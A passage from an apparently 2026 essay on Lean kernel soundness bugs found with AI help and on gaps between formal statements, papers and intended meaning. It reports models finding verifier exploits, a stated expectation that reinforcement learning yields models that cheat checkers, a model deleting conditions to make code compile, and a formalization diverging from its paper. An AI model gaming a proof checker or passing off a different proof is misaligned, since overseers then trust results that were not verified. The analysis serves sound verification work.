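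Lean's elaborator checks the label, so an ordinary definition could not trigger the bug. Kumar's file bypassed the elaborator with a metaprogram, which is Lean code that builds definitions and can pass them straight to the kernel.

nanoda checked the label too, but it had an unrelated bug. An expression that extracts a field from a record also names the record's type, and the older nanoda didn't verify that name. The proof therefore used, as its unchecked label, an ill-typed expression that the older nanoda happened to accept. Leonardo de Moura's postmortem, which skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes at length, says that Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug and that its fix came a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean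 developer, suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had only just become available.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The developers pushed a fix within an hour and released version 4.32.2 the same day. According to Lean's notes (2026) for that version, the exploit worked even against Comparator, and anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs should also update nanoda. The bad definition is now a standard test, Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*. In its results, the only programs that still accept the definition are an old release of the official kernel and a program that parses files without checking them.

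According to *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, a LessWrong post from September 2026, Kumar used the bug playfully to help launch a company whose product relies on Candle, and was not trying to fool mathematicians. The post also says that any reviewer, including Claude, could find out that the proof was a cheat.

### August: propositions in disguise

The reports led the developers to review the kernel more thoroughly. Lean's notes (2026) for version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list twelve kernel-related changes, including the two July fixes. Three of the other ten close further soundness holes, one of which could let a false proof past Comparator unless the user also ran an outside checker such as nanoda.

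That hole was in how the kernel recognises propositions, which it must do to stop programs from extracting data from proofs. Propositions are the types in universe 0, but Lean has many ways to write 0, including `imax 1 0`, which simplifies to 0 just as 1 × 0 does. Lean's *Test "proj-of-imax-prop"* contains a proof of `False` that works on any kernel that checks only for a literal 0. Such a kernel doesn't recognise a proposition whose universe is written another way, so it lets the proof extract data from it.

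### September: an equality question with two answers

Version 4.34.0 followed on 14 September. Lean's notes (2026) describe three more ways to prove `False`. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three after using the company's internal models. One came from a cache and turned an abstract fact about Lean's logic into a practical problem.

The kernel's test for definitional equality misses some equalities. It can confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, but fail to confirm that A equals C.

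A kernel compares the same expressions repeatedly, so Lean's kernel recorded which expressions it had found equal by putting them in the same group. After it confirmed A = B and B = C, all three were in one group, so it could then report A and C as equal, even though its equality test could not establish this by itself.

That answer was right, but the cache did not lead the kernel to it every time, so the same question could get "yes" at one moment and "no" at another. The answer depended on which comparisons the kernel had made earlier. It also depended on incidental features of the expressions, because the kernel used the groups only if two expressions had the same hash, a number that programs compute from data to speed up lookups.

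This was dangerous when the kernel processed a new inductive type. For every such type, it generates a principle of induction and a rule for computing with it. For the whole numbers, the user of the principle supplies a result for 0 and a step function, which takes a number n and the result for n and returns the result for n + 1. The step function receives the result for n because n itself belongs to the type being defined. In a more complicated definition, whether an argument belongs to the type can depend on an equality test. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* shows what happened next:

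1. When the kernel wrote down the type of the induction principle, the equality test succeeded. The argument counted as a member of the new type, so the step function had to accept an extra input, the induction hypothesis.
2. When the kernel wrote the computation rule, the same test failed. The rule therefore did not supply the induction hypothesis.
3. When the rule ran, the next input went into the empty place, and the computation gave a result of the wrong type.
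4. The proof used this to build an expression that officially is a proposition but computes to `Bool`, the type whose values are `true` and `false`. All proofs of a proposition are equal, so true = false, and `False` follows.

The official kernel accepted this proof in versions 4.28.0, 4.29.1 and 4.33.0. Exporting the proof and rechecking it with the same kernel did not catch the error, because the kernel made the same mistake when it rebuilt the induction principle. nanoda and most other kernels that build the principle in their own way rejected the proof.

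An OpenAI agent found another exploit of the cache. In Lean's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"*, the kernel accepts a type as a proposition in one place but fails to recognise it as one in another, where it lets the proof extract data.

The developers replaced the groups with a list of pairs that the kernel has actually compared, so earlier comparisons no longer affect the answer. They also made the kernel check that each of its own computation rules gives a result of the type that the induction principle specifies. Checking only that each rule is well-typed was not enough, because a function applied to too few inputs is still a well-typed expression.

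### When a missed equality is not harmless

An equality test that misses some equalities is safe only if the kernel responds to a failed test by rejecting something. The worst outcome should then be that the kernel rejects a valid proof. Another of Selsam's reports concerned a place where the kernel responded to a failed test by accepting something.

Before allowing a proof to extract data from a value, the kernel checks whether the value's type is a proposition by computing which universe the type belongs to. If this computation got stuck, the kernel used to conclude that the type was not a proposition and permit the extraction. Lean's *Test "proj-of-subst-prop"* exploits this without using the cache. It exchanges a proof of one proposition for a proof of a definitionally equal one, which the logic allows. The computation then gets stuck because it needs an equality that the kernel's equality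 test misses. The kernel now rejects a term when this happens.

nanoda had the same gap and accepted the same false proof. The developers believe that Lean4Lean did not have it.

### Bugs underneath the kernel

Selsam's remaining report described a bug in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory while Lean programs run. The runtime counts the references to each piece of data and frees the memory when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, so on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a specially built proof could push the count past its maximum and back to zero. The kernel then kept using memory that the runtime had already freed, and the models extended this into a proof of `False`. This would have worked even if the kernel had implemented all its typing rules correctly. Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda, were unaffected.

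Five days before that release, the security company Trail of Bits published another false proof that bypassed the kernel's logic. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that the company's researchers found the underlying flaw while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new code-review skill. The flaw was in a function that extracts parts of text strings. Lean has a logical definition of this function for proofs and a faster compiled version for running programs, and the two did not match. The false proof relied on the compiled version. The blue check marks in the editor gave no warning of this, but the proof's list of axioms included the axiom that allows it, which Comparator's usual settings forbid. Trail of Bits stresses that this was not a soundness bug in the kernel.

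### Are several kernels enough?

In March, de Moura had argued that independently written kernels catch one another's errors, and Hindustan Times made the same argument about the Riemann proof. The bugs that could survive an export are a small test of that argument.

| False proof | Official kernel | nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collatz, July | accepted | older version accepted, through another bug | had the same bug |
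| Equality cache, September | accepted | rejected | rejects |
| Stuck proposition, September | accepted | accepted | believed unaffected |
| Counter overflow, September | accepted | unaffected | uses the same runtime |

The argument is strongest when mistakes occur at random. If each of two kernels wrongly accepted one bad proof in a thousand, and their failures were unrelated, both would accept only one bad proof in a million. But Kumar's proof deliberately combined two unrelated bugs, and rewarding an AI system for accepted proofs gives it an incentive to look for such combinations.

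De Moura's postmortem concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the Collatz proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both kernels up to date. Updating would have been enough for the Collatz proof, because nanoda's fix was already out and its current version would have rejected the file. With the stuck proposition, however, the official kernel and nanoda shared a gap that updating both before September would not have closed. The checker believed to be free of that gap is Lean4Lean, even though Lean's own page on it describes it as derived from the official kernel and "not really an independent implementation". So a separate origin does not reliably predict which mistakes a checker will avoid.

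The Lean FRO promised in July to invest in more hardening, tests and independent checkers. Breitner has also been working on lean-inductive-models, which rebuilds Lean's inductive types from simpler ones so that a simpler kernel could check them. This moves Lean towards Isabelle's approach. The tool also caught both exploits of the equality cache.

Max and Thomas, who wrote the LessWrong post, disagree about whether all this will be enough, and have bet $256 on it. Max wins if, within a year, a flawed AI-generated Lean proof passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it, and the flaw still takes at least 48 hours to find. Max expects this because reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. He adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI's models found their bugs when asked to or while trying to earn rewards in training.

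Thomas, who reviews metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts will notice. An exploit usually looks wrong when examined in some other way. For instance, if someone writes out the bad definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, Lean's elaborator reports an error. Because the export is inert, investigators can safely run many such tests on it. Thomas worries more about a small exploit hidden in a huge file, and AI systems already write files far too long to read. Relying on experts to notice exploits is therefore best suited to a famous result that they have decided to investigate, and would help less with the millions of proofs that a checker accepts during training, which nobody examines.

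### What bug counts measure

The number of reported soundness bugs is only a rough way to compare proof assistants. By that measure, Lean 3's kernel, with none reported, does better than Rocq, whose developers keep a public list of critical bugs that Carneiro cites. Paulson does not claim a clean record for Isabelle, and wrote on his blog, Machine Logic, that for all he knew "a new and monstrous bug" might turn up the next day.

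Lean's record shows that these figures mean little without knowing how hard people looked for bugs. Between 22 July and 14 September 2026, the release notes describe eight soundness bugs in the kernel and the code around it. At least one, the equality cache bug, had been there since version 4.28.0 or earlier. The count rose suddenly because AI systems, and developers reacting to them, had started searching intensively. Part of the difference from Lean 3 may still be real, since Lean 4's kernel does more. But a system with few reported bugs may have had fewer people, or weaker models, trying to break it. A fair comparison would give the same model the same time and equally good hints for each system, which Stérin's experiment did not do.

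### The logic and the program

In all these cases a program accepted something that Lean's logic does not allow, such as an ill-typed label or a computation rule that omits the induction hypothesis. In his postmortem, De Moura called the Collatz flaw "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory", and the later flaws were also implementation bugs. Carneiro's consistency proof shows that no derivation of `False` exists, and Kumar and the OpenAI models did not produce one. The fixes added checks or made the kernel's answers stable, and did not change Lean's axioms. Kumar's file also provided no evidence about the Collatz conjecture.

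Lean's logic and program are less clearly separated than this suggests. Carneiro's proof covers an older version without nested inductive types, and Thomas complains that Lean's present type theory is in effect "whatever the kernel accepts". He would like a written specification that someone could prove the kernel follows. The bugs of 2026 were easy to classify without one, because no reasonable account of Lean's rules would allow an ill-typed expression. But if an AI system found a contradiction in an unspecified part of the language, the developers would have to decide what the rules were before they could say whether the kernel had broken them.

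## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

In January 2012 Matthias Schmalz, who was writing a thesis at ETH Zurich, asked Isabelle's mailing list when anyone had last seen a soundness bug in its core. Paulson answered that he had "never seen a piece of work spoilt by soundness bugs in a theorem prover", but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms and proofs of irrelevant properties. The bugs of 2026 make the first part of his answer less reassuring. The other problems he listed can occur even with a perfect kernel, because a proof it accepts may still prove something irrelevant.

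A kernel can check a proof against a formal statement by fixed rules because both are written in the same logic. No such rules determine whether a formal statement matches an English one, because English has no list of rules that settles what each sentence means. Somebody could write rules for a small part of English for a program to apply, but a person would still have to judge whether those rules capture what speakers mean. Comparator can't check the match with English either, because it only compares one formal statement with another.

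### An account that can never be overdrawn

Formalization is the translation of an informal statement or argument into a formal language, and it is faithful if it preserves the meaning. Suppose a bank wants a proof that no withdrawal makes a balance negative, and a model writes this in Lean:

```
theorem no_overdraft (balance amount : Nat) :
    0 ≤ balance - amount := Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean accepts it. `Nat` is the type of whole numbers from 0 upwards, which seems reasonable for money counted in cents. But subtraction on `Nat` has to return another `Nat`, so Lean returns 0 whenever the true answer is negative. If a customer with 50 cents withdraws 80, the new balance is 50 − 80 = 0. The proof, `Nat.zero_le`, is the fact that no `Nat` is below 0, so it would work for any calculation in `Nat`. With `Int`, which includes negative numbers, the statement is false, and 50 and 80 are a counterexample.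 The failed proof would have shown the bank that it must check the balance before paying out.

Division has a similar convention. Lean sets 1/0 to 0, so the statement "no number x satisfies 1/x = 0", which is true in ordinary mathematics, is false in Lean. The convention saves users from proving that a denominator is nonzero every time they write a fraction. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, list these conventions among the common sources of error in formal problem sets. They also describe a problem whose translated hypotheses contradicted each other, so the conclusion followed immediately by the principle of explosion.

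Such errors can be hard to see even for someone looking for them. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent translated the textbook statement that a nonempty set of n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The translation looks the same as the original, symbol for symbol. But in Mathlib, the "inverse" of a matrix that has none is defined as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition and does not contain the identity. Three people rated the translation's faithfulness 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

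Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, use a default value of this kind to prove an impossibility theorem. A textbook might define n as the smallest number for which a certain equation has no solution in whole numbers, set r = 1/(n + 1), and remark that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If the equation has a solution for every number, then n and r do not exist. Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so Lean would set r to 1 and prove the remark anyway. Bastounis and colleagues show that no program can decide, for every equation in such a family, whether n exists, even with an oracle that identifies which programs stop.

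They conclude that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. That depends on their view that a text about a number that does not exist has no faithful translation. A translator could instead write "there is a smallest such n, and the r defined from it satisfies the equation". This statement is false if n does not exist, and the translator can write it without determining whether n exists. The theorem does show that no translator, human or machine, can always tell whether a text makes sense.

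### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. The company released a written proof and a Lean formalization together. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, its agents found the argument, and GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours formalizing and verifying it.

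Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean code in October and found that they contain different proofs, although many readers had assumed that the code verified the paper. One difference concerns Lemma 8.6, about functions on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined. Given such a function F with average zero, the lemma gives another function whose rate of change in a fixed direction is F. In the paper, bounds on F and its derivatives up to order m + 4 give bounds on the new function's derivatives up to order m. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires derivatives of F up to order m + 5, so it is weaker than the lemma because it assumes more to reach the same kind of conclusion. The paper's argument adds up terms that shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, whereas the Lean proof uses the extra derivative to make them shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)⁴.

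The other, larger difference is in the proof that a solution is unique. The paper bounds the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region, using a published theorem about a family of operators called the Riesz transforms. The Lean proof needs only an easier case of that theorem. It combines that case with a different inequality and gets a different bound, which is hard to compare with the paper's.

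Neither difference casts doubt on the result. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. But anyone who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in other work can rely only on the paper. This matters because the paper is so difficult to check by reading. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page manuscript is technically correct but have so far learned very little from it.

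The way models formalize proofs makes such differences likely. A model revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts a proof of the final theorem, and nothing in that process rewards it for following the paper. Bastounis and colleagues showed this with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a "proof" of this that factors p as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 the product is −1 and p is 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. A user who took the Lean code as confirmation of the original argument would have been misled.

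A faithful final statement is therefore enough for someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true. Certifying a paper also requires the formalization to match the paper's lemmas and arguments.

### A verified program that crashed

In software, the formal statement is a specification of what a program should do. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used zlib compression library, and proved it correct. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original.

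This theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged. It covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, not damaged or hostile files from elsewhere. The project has further proofs about the compression format, but none about the code that opens ZIP archives.

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when its author had a Claude agent attack lean-zip in 2026. The author first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up on learning that the code was verified. It then ran the program about 105 million times on malformed inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find two faults elsewhere:

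- **The archive reader.** A ZIP file states how large its contents are, and lean-zip believed it. A 156-byte file that claimed to hold several exabytes made the program ask for more memory than the computer had and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the claim against the size of the file.
- **Lean's runtime.** To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. If n was close to 2⁶⁴, the sum wrapped round to a small number, so the runtime reserved about 23 bytes and then tried to read n bytes into them. This affected every version of Lean up to that time.

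The crash came from a specification that left out part of the program, and a theorem about the archive reader could have prevented it. No theorem about lean-zip's Lean code could have ruled out the runtime fault. Such theorems describe what the code computes according to Lean's logic, and they are guaranteed to hold for the running program only if the runtime executes the code correctly.

### How often translations are wrong

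Measured error rates vary greatly with the translator, the judge and the difficulty of the statements. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) re-examined miniF2F, a set of competition problems that people had formalized and many companies use to test their provers. Zhang and colleagues tested AI translators on 227 statements from university textbooks. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, formalized the main theorems of 50 recent papers from a leading journal.

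| Source | Translator | How faithfulness was judged | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* | people | human audit | about 40% contained an error |
| Zhang and colleagues | agent built on GPT-5.2 | two AI judges, then three people on whatever the judges rejected | at least 54 of 198 (27%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | one AI judge, then two other models on its rejections | at least 1 of 214 (0.5%) |
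| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | as for GPT-6 Astra | at least 3 of 218 (1.4%) |
| Browning and colleagues | experts, by hand | AI audit, with people reviewing its findings | 11 of 50 (22%) |

The three rows from Zhang and colleagues count only translations that Lean accepted as well formed. The two newer models had much lower error rates than the GPT-5.2 agent, but nobody reviewed the newer models' translations that the judge had accepted, so their true error rates could be higher. Claude Opus 5.5 also helped review its own rejected translations, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. The table also doesn't show that the newer models translate better than experts. Theorems from research papers are far harder to state than textbook exercises, and the experts' 11 mistakes are those that remained after a careful manual review.

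Feedback from Lean helps a translator less than the compile rate suggests. When Zhang and colleagues let the GPT-5.2 agent see Lean's error messages, the share of statements that compiled rose by an average of 49 percentage points, but 22 of those points were translations that failed the judges' test. Error messages flag malformed code, and the model can clear one by deleting the condition that caused it.

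AI judges are now the usual way to measure faithfulness, but they are unreliable on difficult cases. The automatic judge in *Sage* (2026) agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 71% of 45 translations chosen to be hard. *Fyan* (2026) tested a more structured audit on 300 statements, requiring a model to classify each difference between the English and the Lean. The audit still missed 46 unfaithful statements, each time because the model had classified a real difference as a harmless change of notation.

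As translators improve, a judge's rejections also become less likely to be correct. If 300 of 1,000 translations are bad, a judge that catches 90% of bad translations and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones will reject 270 bad ones and 70 good ones. If only 10 are bad, the same judge will reject 9 bad ones and 99 good ones. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern when GPT-5.2 judged translations by the two newer models. Only 4 of its 54 rejections were translation errors.

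In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, mainly using other AI systems to check that the statements were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who found serious errors in the result. Meta had reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one among them without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the algebraic geometry translation had succeeded only on results already in Mathlib.

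### Reading the definitions

In the 2012 discussion, the computer scientist Randy Pollack wrote that users must read and understand the statement of any theorem they want to believe, along with every definition it depends on. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case, because Mathlib already had a definition that many people had examined. In the discussion that Rute (2025) started with *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Timothy Chow thought it much harder to check that a Lean theorem matches a lemma in a preprint. An ordinary referee has no established definition to compare the theorem with, even if the author is honest and helpful.

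Expert review is also slow. Browning and colleagues spent ten months on their 50 statements, and most of the other 157 papers from the same period need definitions that Mathlib does not have yet. The experts also had to decide what "faithful" should mean when the source was wrong. In seven of the 50 papers, the published theorem was false because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. For example, one theorem about polynomials fails when there are zero variables, a case its statement allows. A literal translation would have been unprovable, so the team wrote what the papers' authors had presumably meant, and asked them where this was unclear.

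*M2F* (2026), a project that translates whole textbooks and papers, relies only on human experts to judge whether its formal statements are faithful to the source, because AI reviewers may miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the statements. The experts found nothing to correct in the textbook statements they audited. However, the project kept no record of individual decisions, so outsiders can't tell how thorough the audit was.

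### Comparing two translations

If two people formalize a statement separately, a slip by either of them should show up when a program tries to prove the two versions equivalent. Zhang and colleagues tried this on only 40 statements, each with a translation that an expert had confirmed. They paired the confirmed translations with others that the AI judges had accepted, and used a program called BEq to try to prove each version in a pair from the other. BEq succeeded for 113 of the 183 pairs. These were all 46 pairs written in essentially the same way, but only 67 of the 137 written differently. A failure means only that BEq ran out of attempts, so the other 70 pairs may still be equivalent.

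A successful equivalence proof can also mislead, because any two theorems are logically equivalent. "There are infinitely many odd numbers" and "there are infinitely many primes" are both provable, so Lean can prove that each implies the other by proving each one separately. BEq therefore accepts a proof only if it uses the statement it starts from. This doesn't help when two translators make the same mistake. Anyone who overlooks Mathlib's convention about matrix inverses will write the same faulty line as the AI agent, and BEq would certify the two lines as equivalent.

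Translating the Lean statement back into English lets someone who doesn't know Lean compare it with the original. Bastounis and colleagues object that the return translation must also be faithful, so there are two translations to check. The matrix example shows how this comparison could miss an error. A model would naturally translate A⁻¹ as "the inverse of A", and the English would be almost identical to the textbook's.

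### Testing statements like software

One can test a statement instead of reading it. Browning and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to check special cases of their 50 statements and look for disproofs or suspiciously simple proofs. This is how they found the 11 mistakes that their reviewers had missed, and they report that nobody has found another since the release in August.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search for such problems automatically and ran them on 13 versions of five well-known problem sets. The programs found 398 faults that a machine could certify, such as counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses, though half of these were unproved axioms in a single set. Some faults had made AI provers look worse than they were by making problems impossible to solve. After the researchers corrected 20 of these problems, one prover solved three of them and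 another solved two.

A faulty statement may also be too easy to prove. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved a formal version of Problem 124, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than the question Erdős had intended, but nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. An unexpectedly short proof can be a sign of such a fault, but only if somebody knows roughly how hard the problem should be.

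Tests of this kind catch statements that are false or trivial, but they are much less likely to catch one that is true, hard to prove and slightly different from what was intended.

### What the screen shows

All of these checks assume that the statement on the screen matches the one in the computer's memory. Freek Wiedijk coined the term Pollack-consistency, after Randy Pollack, for the requirement that a proof assistant should not mislead its users about what it has proved. He tied it to an automatic test of whether the system, after printing a formula and reading it back, gets the original formula.

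Mark Adams, in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), shows HOL Light failing the test. HOL Light writes `!` for "every" and `?` for "some", and it lets a variable have any name, including one with spaces and punctuation. Adams created a variable named `!y. y` and proved that some number x equals it, which is trivially true. HOL Light printed the theorem as `?x. !y. y = x`. Anyone would read this as "there is a number x that every number y equals", which is false. The kernel worked correctly, and rechecking the proof with another kernel would not help if the second system printed the theorem the same way. The Lean file in which "+" secretly means multiplication misleads readers in a similar way.

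Printing every formula in full, with all types and brackets, would remove the ambiguity, but Adams shows that this makes even a short formula almost unreadable. He wrote the proof assistant HOL Zero partly to print formulas that are both readable and unambiguous, and offered $100 to anyone who found a new way to deceive it.

### Auditing a formal proof

Adams argues that major formal proofs need an independent audit, much as engineers certify safety-critical equipment. The auditor should establish that the code runs and produces the theorem, that the theorem and its definitions have the intended meaning, that nobody has added a dangerous axiom, and that the display can be trusted. Adams advises auditors to assume malice, because contributors may work for money or reputation.

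His main example was the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Tom Hales's team finished it in 2014 after about 20 person-years of work. The last theorem in HOL Light states that the conjecture follows from two assumptions, a classification of certain graphs and a long list of inequalities. The team proved the classification in Isabelle/HOL and the inequalities in about 600 separate sessions of HOL Light. Each part can be correct even if a definition differs between them, so an auditor has to compare the definitions across all the sessions and both systems.

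Adams recommends inspecting the final list of axioms, definitions and theorems rather than the hundreds of thousands of lines that produced them, and replaying the proof in a second system that displays formulas reliably. He also shows that reading the code gives little protection. Early in the paper he prints a typical extract from the Kepler proof. Several pages later he reveals that he had changed its lemma into a false one, which HOL Light accepted because of a known weakness.

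This approach suits proofs by AI systems because the part an auditor must understand need not grow with the length of the proof. But it covers only the final theorem and the definitions behind it. Such an audit of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code could confirm that the code solves the prize problem without revealing that Lemma 8.6 in the paper differs from the version in the code. Finding that difference required comparing the two proofs lemma by lemma. Bastounis and colleagues describe their manual checking as delicate and very time-consuming, although GPT-6 Astra took less than four minutes to point out the missing derivative when they asked it about that lemma.

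## Why the consistency argument does not carry over to natural language

A kernel cannot check reasoning in English, so a guarantee for an assistant that reasons in English would have to come from a theorem about English itself. The obvious model is the normal-form argument, which requires a fixed language, a closed list of rules, a normal form for every derivation, and no normal derivation of falsity without undischarged assumptions. Everyday English meets none of these conditions. Logicians can restore each one for part of the language, usually by giving up something that English speakers rely on.

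### One sentence, two statements

1. Every doctor may prescribe antibiotics.
2. Maria is a doctor, because a university gave her a doctorate in history.
3. So Maria may prescribe antibiotics.

Both premises are true as people normally understand them, and the words fit a valid pattern. The conclusion is false because "doctor" means a physician in line 1 and the holder of a doctorate in line 2. A program that only compared spellings would accept the step. In a formal language, we would have to use either one symbol with a single meaning, which makes one premise false, or two symbols, which makes the inference invalid.

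Ambiguity causes particular trouble for normalization, because we can replace a lemma with its derivation only if the lemma means the same thing where we prove it and where we use it. "Maria is a doctor" could mean that she has a doctorate where we prove it and that she is a physician where we use it.

Context can have the same effect without any ambiguous word. "The pharmacy is open now" may be true when an assistant establishes it at four in the afternoon and false when the user relies on it at midnight. Grammar can also make a sentence ambiguous. "Every nurse checked a chart" can mean that they all checked the same chart or that each checked a chart, possibly a different one.

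The American logician Richard Montague thought none of this sets English apart from formal languages. He had long doubted that ordinary language could have a systematic logic, but changed his mind in the late 1960s. In *Universal Grammar*, Montague (1970) held that there is "no important theoretical difference" between natural languages and the artificial languages of logicians. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics*, he regarded English as a formal language in much the same sense as predicate logic, and its study as part of mathematics rather than psychology.

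His method pairs each English sentence with one or more unambiguous expressions. Each grammatical rule for building these expressions has a matching rule that computes an expression's meaning from the meanings of its parts. The sentence about the nurses has two expressions, one for each reading. The theory also takes context as an input, which determines the meaning of words like "now". Montague applied this method to a deliberately small fragment of English, and linguists have since extended it greatly.

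The unambiguous expressions form a fixed language, but the theory only lists the readings of a sentence. Somebody still has to decide which reading a speaker meant before any rule of inference applies, and making that decision is the same formalization problem as before.

### Inferences that belong to no list

"It is raining, so the streets will be wet" is a good inference, but no rule for "and", "or" or "if" permits it. Logicians traditionally treat it as incomplete, because the conclusion follows by logic alone only if we add the premise "whenever it rains, the streets get wet". The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued that the inference is complete as it stands, and that its correctness depends on what "rain" and "wet" mean. Philosophers call such inferences material inferences. Robert Brandom, who developed the idea, gives the example of inferring from "Pittsburgh is to the west of Philadelphia"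 that Philadelphia is to the east of Pittsburgh.

We could easily add a rule for "west" and "east" to a formal system. The inference from rain to wet streets is harder to formalize, because the premise it seems to be missing, that rain makes streets wet, is false as a general rule. Streets under a roof stay dry, and so does a street under a festival canopy. A true version of the premise would have to mention every exception, and there is no obvious end to them. Hlobil observes in *A Nonmonotonic Sequent Calculus for Inferentialist Expressivists* that material inferences in law, medicine and morality are almost always defeasible, meaning that further information can defeat them.

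A consequence relation is monotonic if adding premises never removes a conclusion. Natural deduction is monotonic because a derivation remains a derivation when we add assumptions. Everyday reasoning is not monotonic. In the usual example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* also uses, we are told only that Tweety is a bird, and we infer that Tweety flies. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin or a kiwi, we withdraw the conclusion.

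In 1980 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter published default logic, which keeps a written list of rules but lets some of them have exceptions. A theory in this logic consists of facts and default rules. The University of Groningen's *Reiter’s logic for default reasoning* names the three parts of a default rule, which for Tweety are as follows.

| Part of the rule | For Tweety |
|---|---|
| prerequisite (must be among the beliefs) | Tweety is a bird |
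| justification (must be consistent with the beliefs) | Tweety flies |
| consequent (joins the beliefs) | Tweety flies |

Suppose the facts are that Tweety is a bird and that no penguin flies. The prerequisite holds, and nothing contradicts the justification, so the rule applies and Tweety flies. It also follows that Tweety is not a penguin. If we add the fact that Tweety is a penguin, the facts alone imply that Tweety doesn't fly, so the justification fails and the rule no longer applies.

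The justification has to be consistent with everything the reasoner ends up believing, including conclusions that other rules add later. Reiter therefore defined a whole set of beliefs at once, which he called an extension. It contains the facts, everything that follows from them, and exactly those consequents that the finished set supports. Some theories have two extensions. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans are normally not, then Richard Nixon, who was both, is a pacifist in one extension and not in the other. Other theories have none. A rule with the justification "the alarm works" and the consequent "the alarm does not work" contradicts its own justification as soon as it applies.

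Reiter proved that an extension is inconsistent only if the facts already are, so we can give up monotonicity and still have a consistency theorem. But we can no longer easily check a derivation. To apply the rule about Tweety, we have to establish that the finished set of beliefs does not imply "Tweety does not fly". If the facts use the full language of predicate logic, no program can confirm this in every case where it is true, so default logic over predicate logic is not a formal system.

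### When lemmas stop working

Defeasible inference also undermines the cut rule, which allows the use of lemmas. Hlobil gives a short proof, and the Tweety example can illustrate it. Here, premises "support" a conclusion if it is a good one to draw from those premises alone.

1. "Tweety is a bird" supports "Tweety flies".
2. "Tweety is a penguin" and "Tweety flies" together support "Tweety flies", since any premises support what is already among them.
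3. Cutting on the lemma "Tweety flies" joins these two inferences. So "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety is a penguin" support "Tweety flies".

Line 3 is wrong, so a relation that allows exceptions cannot obey the cut rule in Gentzen's form. The same problem arises when cut elimination moves the derivation of a lemma into a larger argument, because that argument may contain an assumption that defeats the derivation.

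A more cautious version of cut requires both inferences to start from the same premises. If some premises support A, and the same premises together with A support C, then the premises alone support C. This requirement blocks the argument about Tweety, because the penguin is mentioned only in line 2. In *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor defend this version and note that many interesting nonmonotonic systems satisfy it, including default logic.

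However, it fails on some probabilistic readings of "support". Suppose that premises support a conclusion if they make it at least 90% likely. Of the parcels that a shop posts on Monday, 90% reach the depot on Tuesday, and 90% of those are delivered on Wednesday. If none of the rest of Monday's parcels are delivered on Wednesday, only 81% of Monday's parcels are delivered that day. Combining two inferences that each meet the 90% standard can therefore produce one that falls below it.

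Hlobil shows that even the cautious version has to go if "if" obeys its usual rules, which make premises support "if B, then A" exactly when they support A once B joins them:

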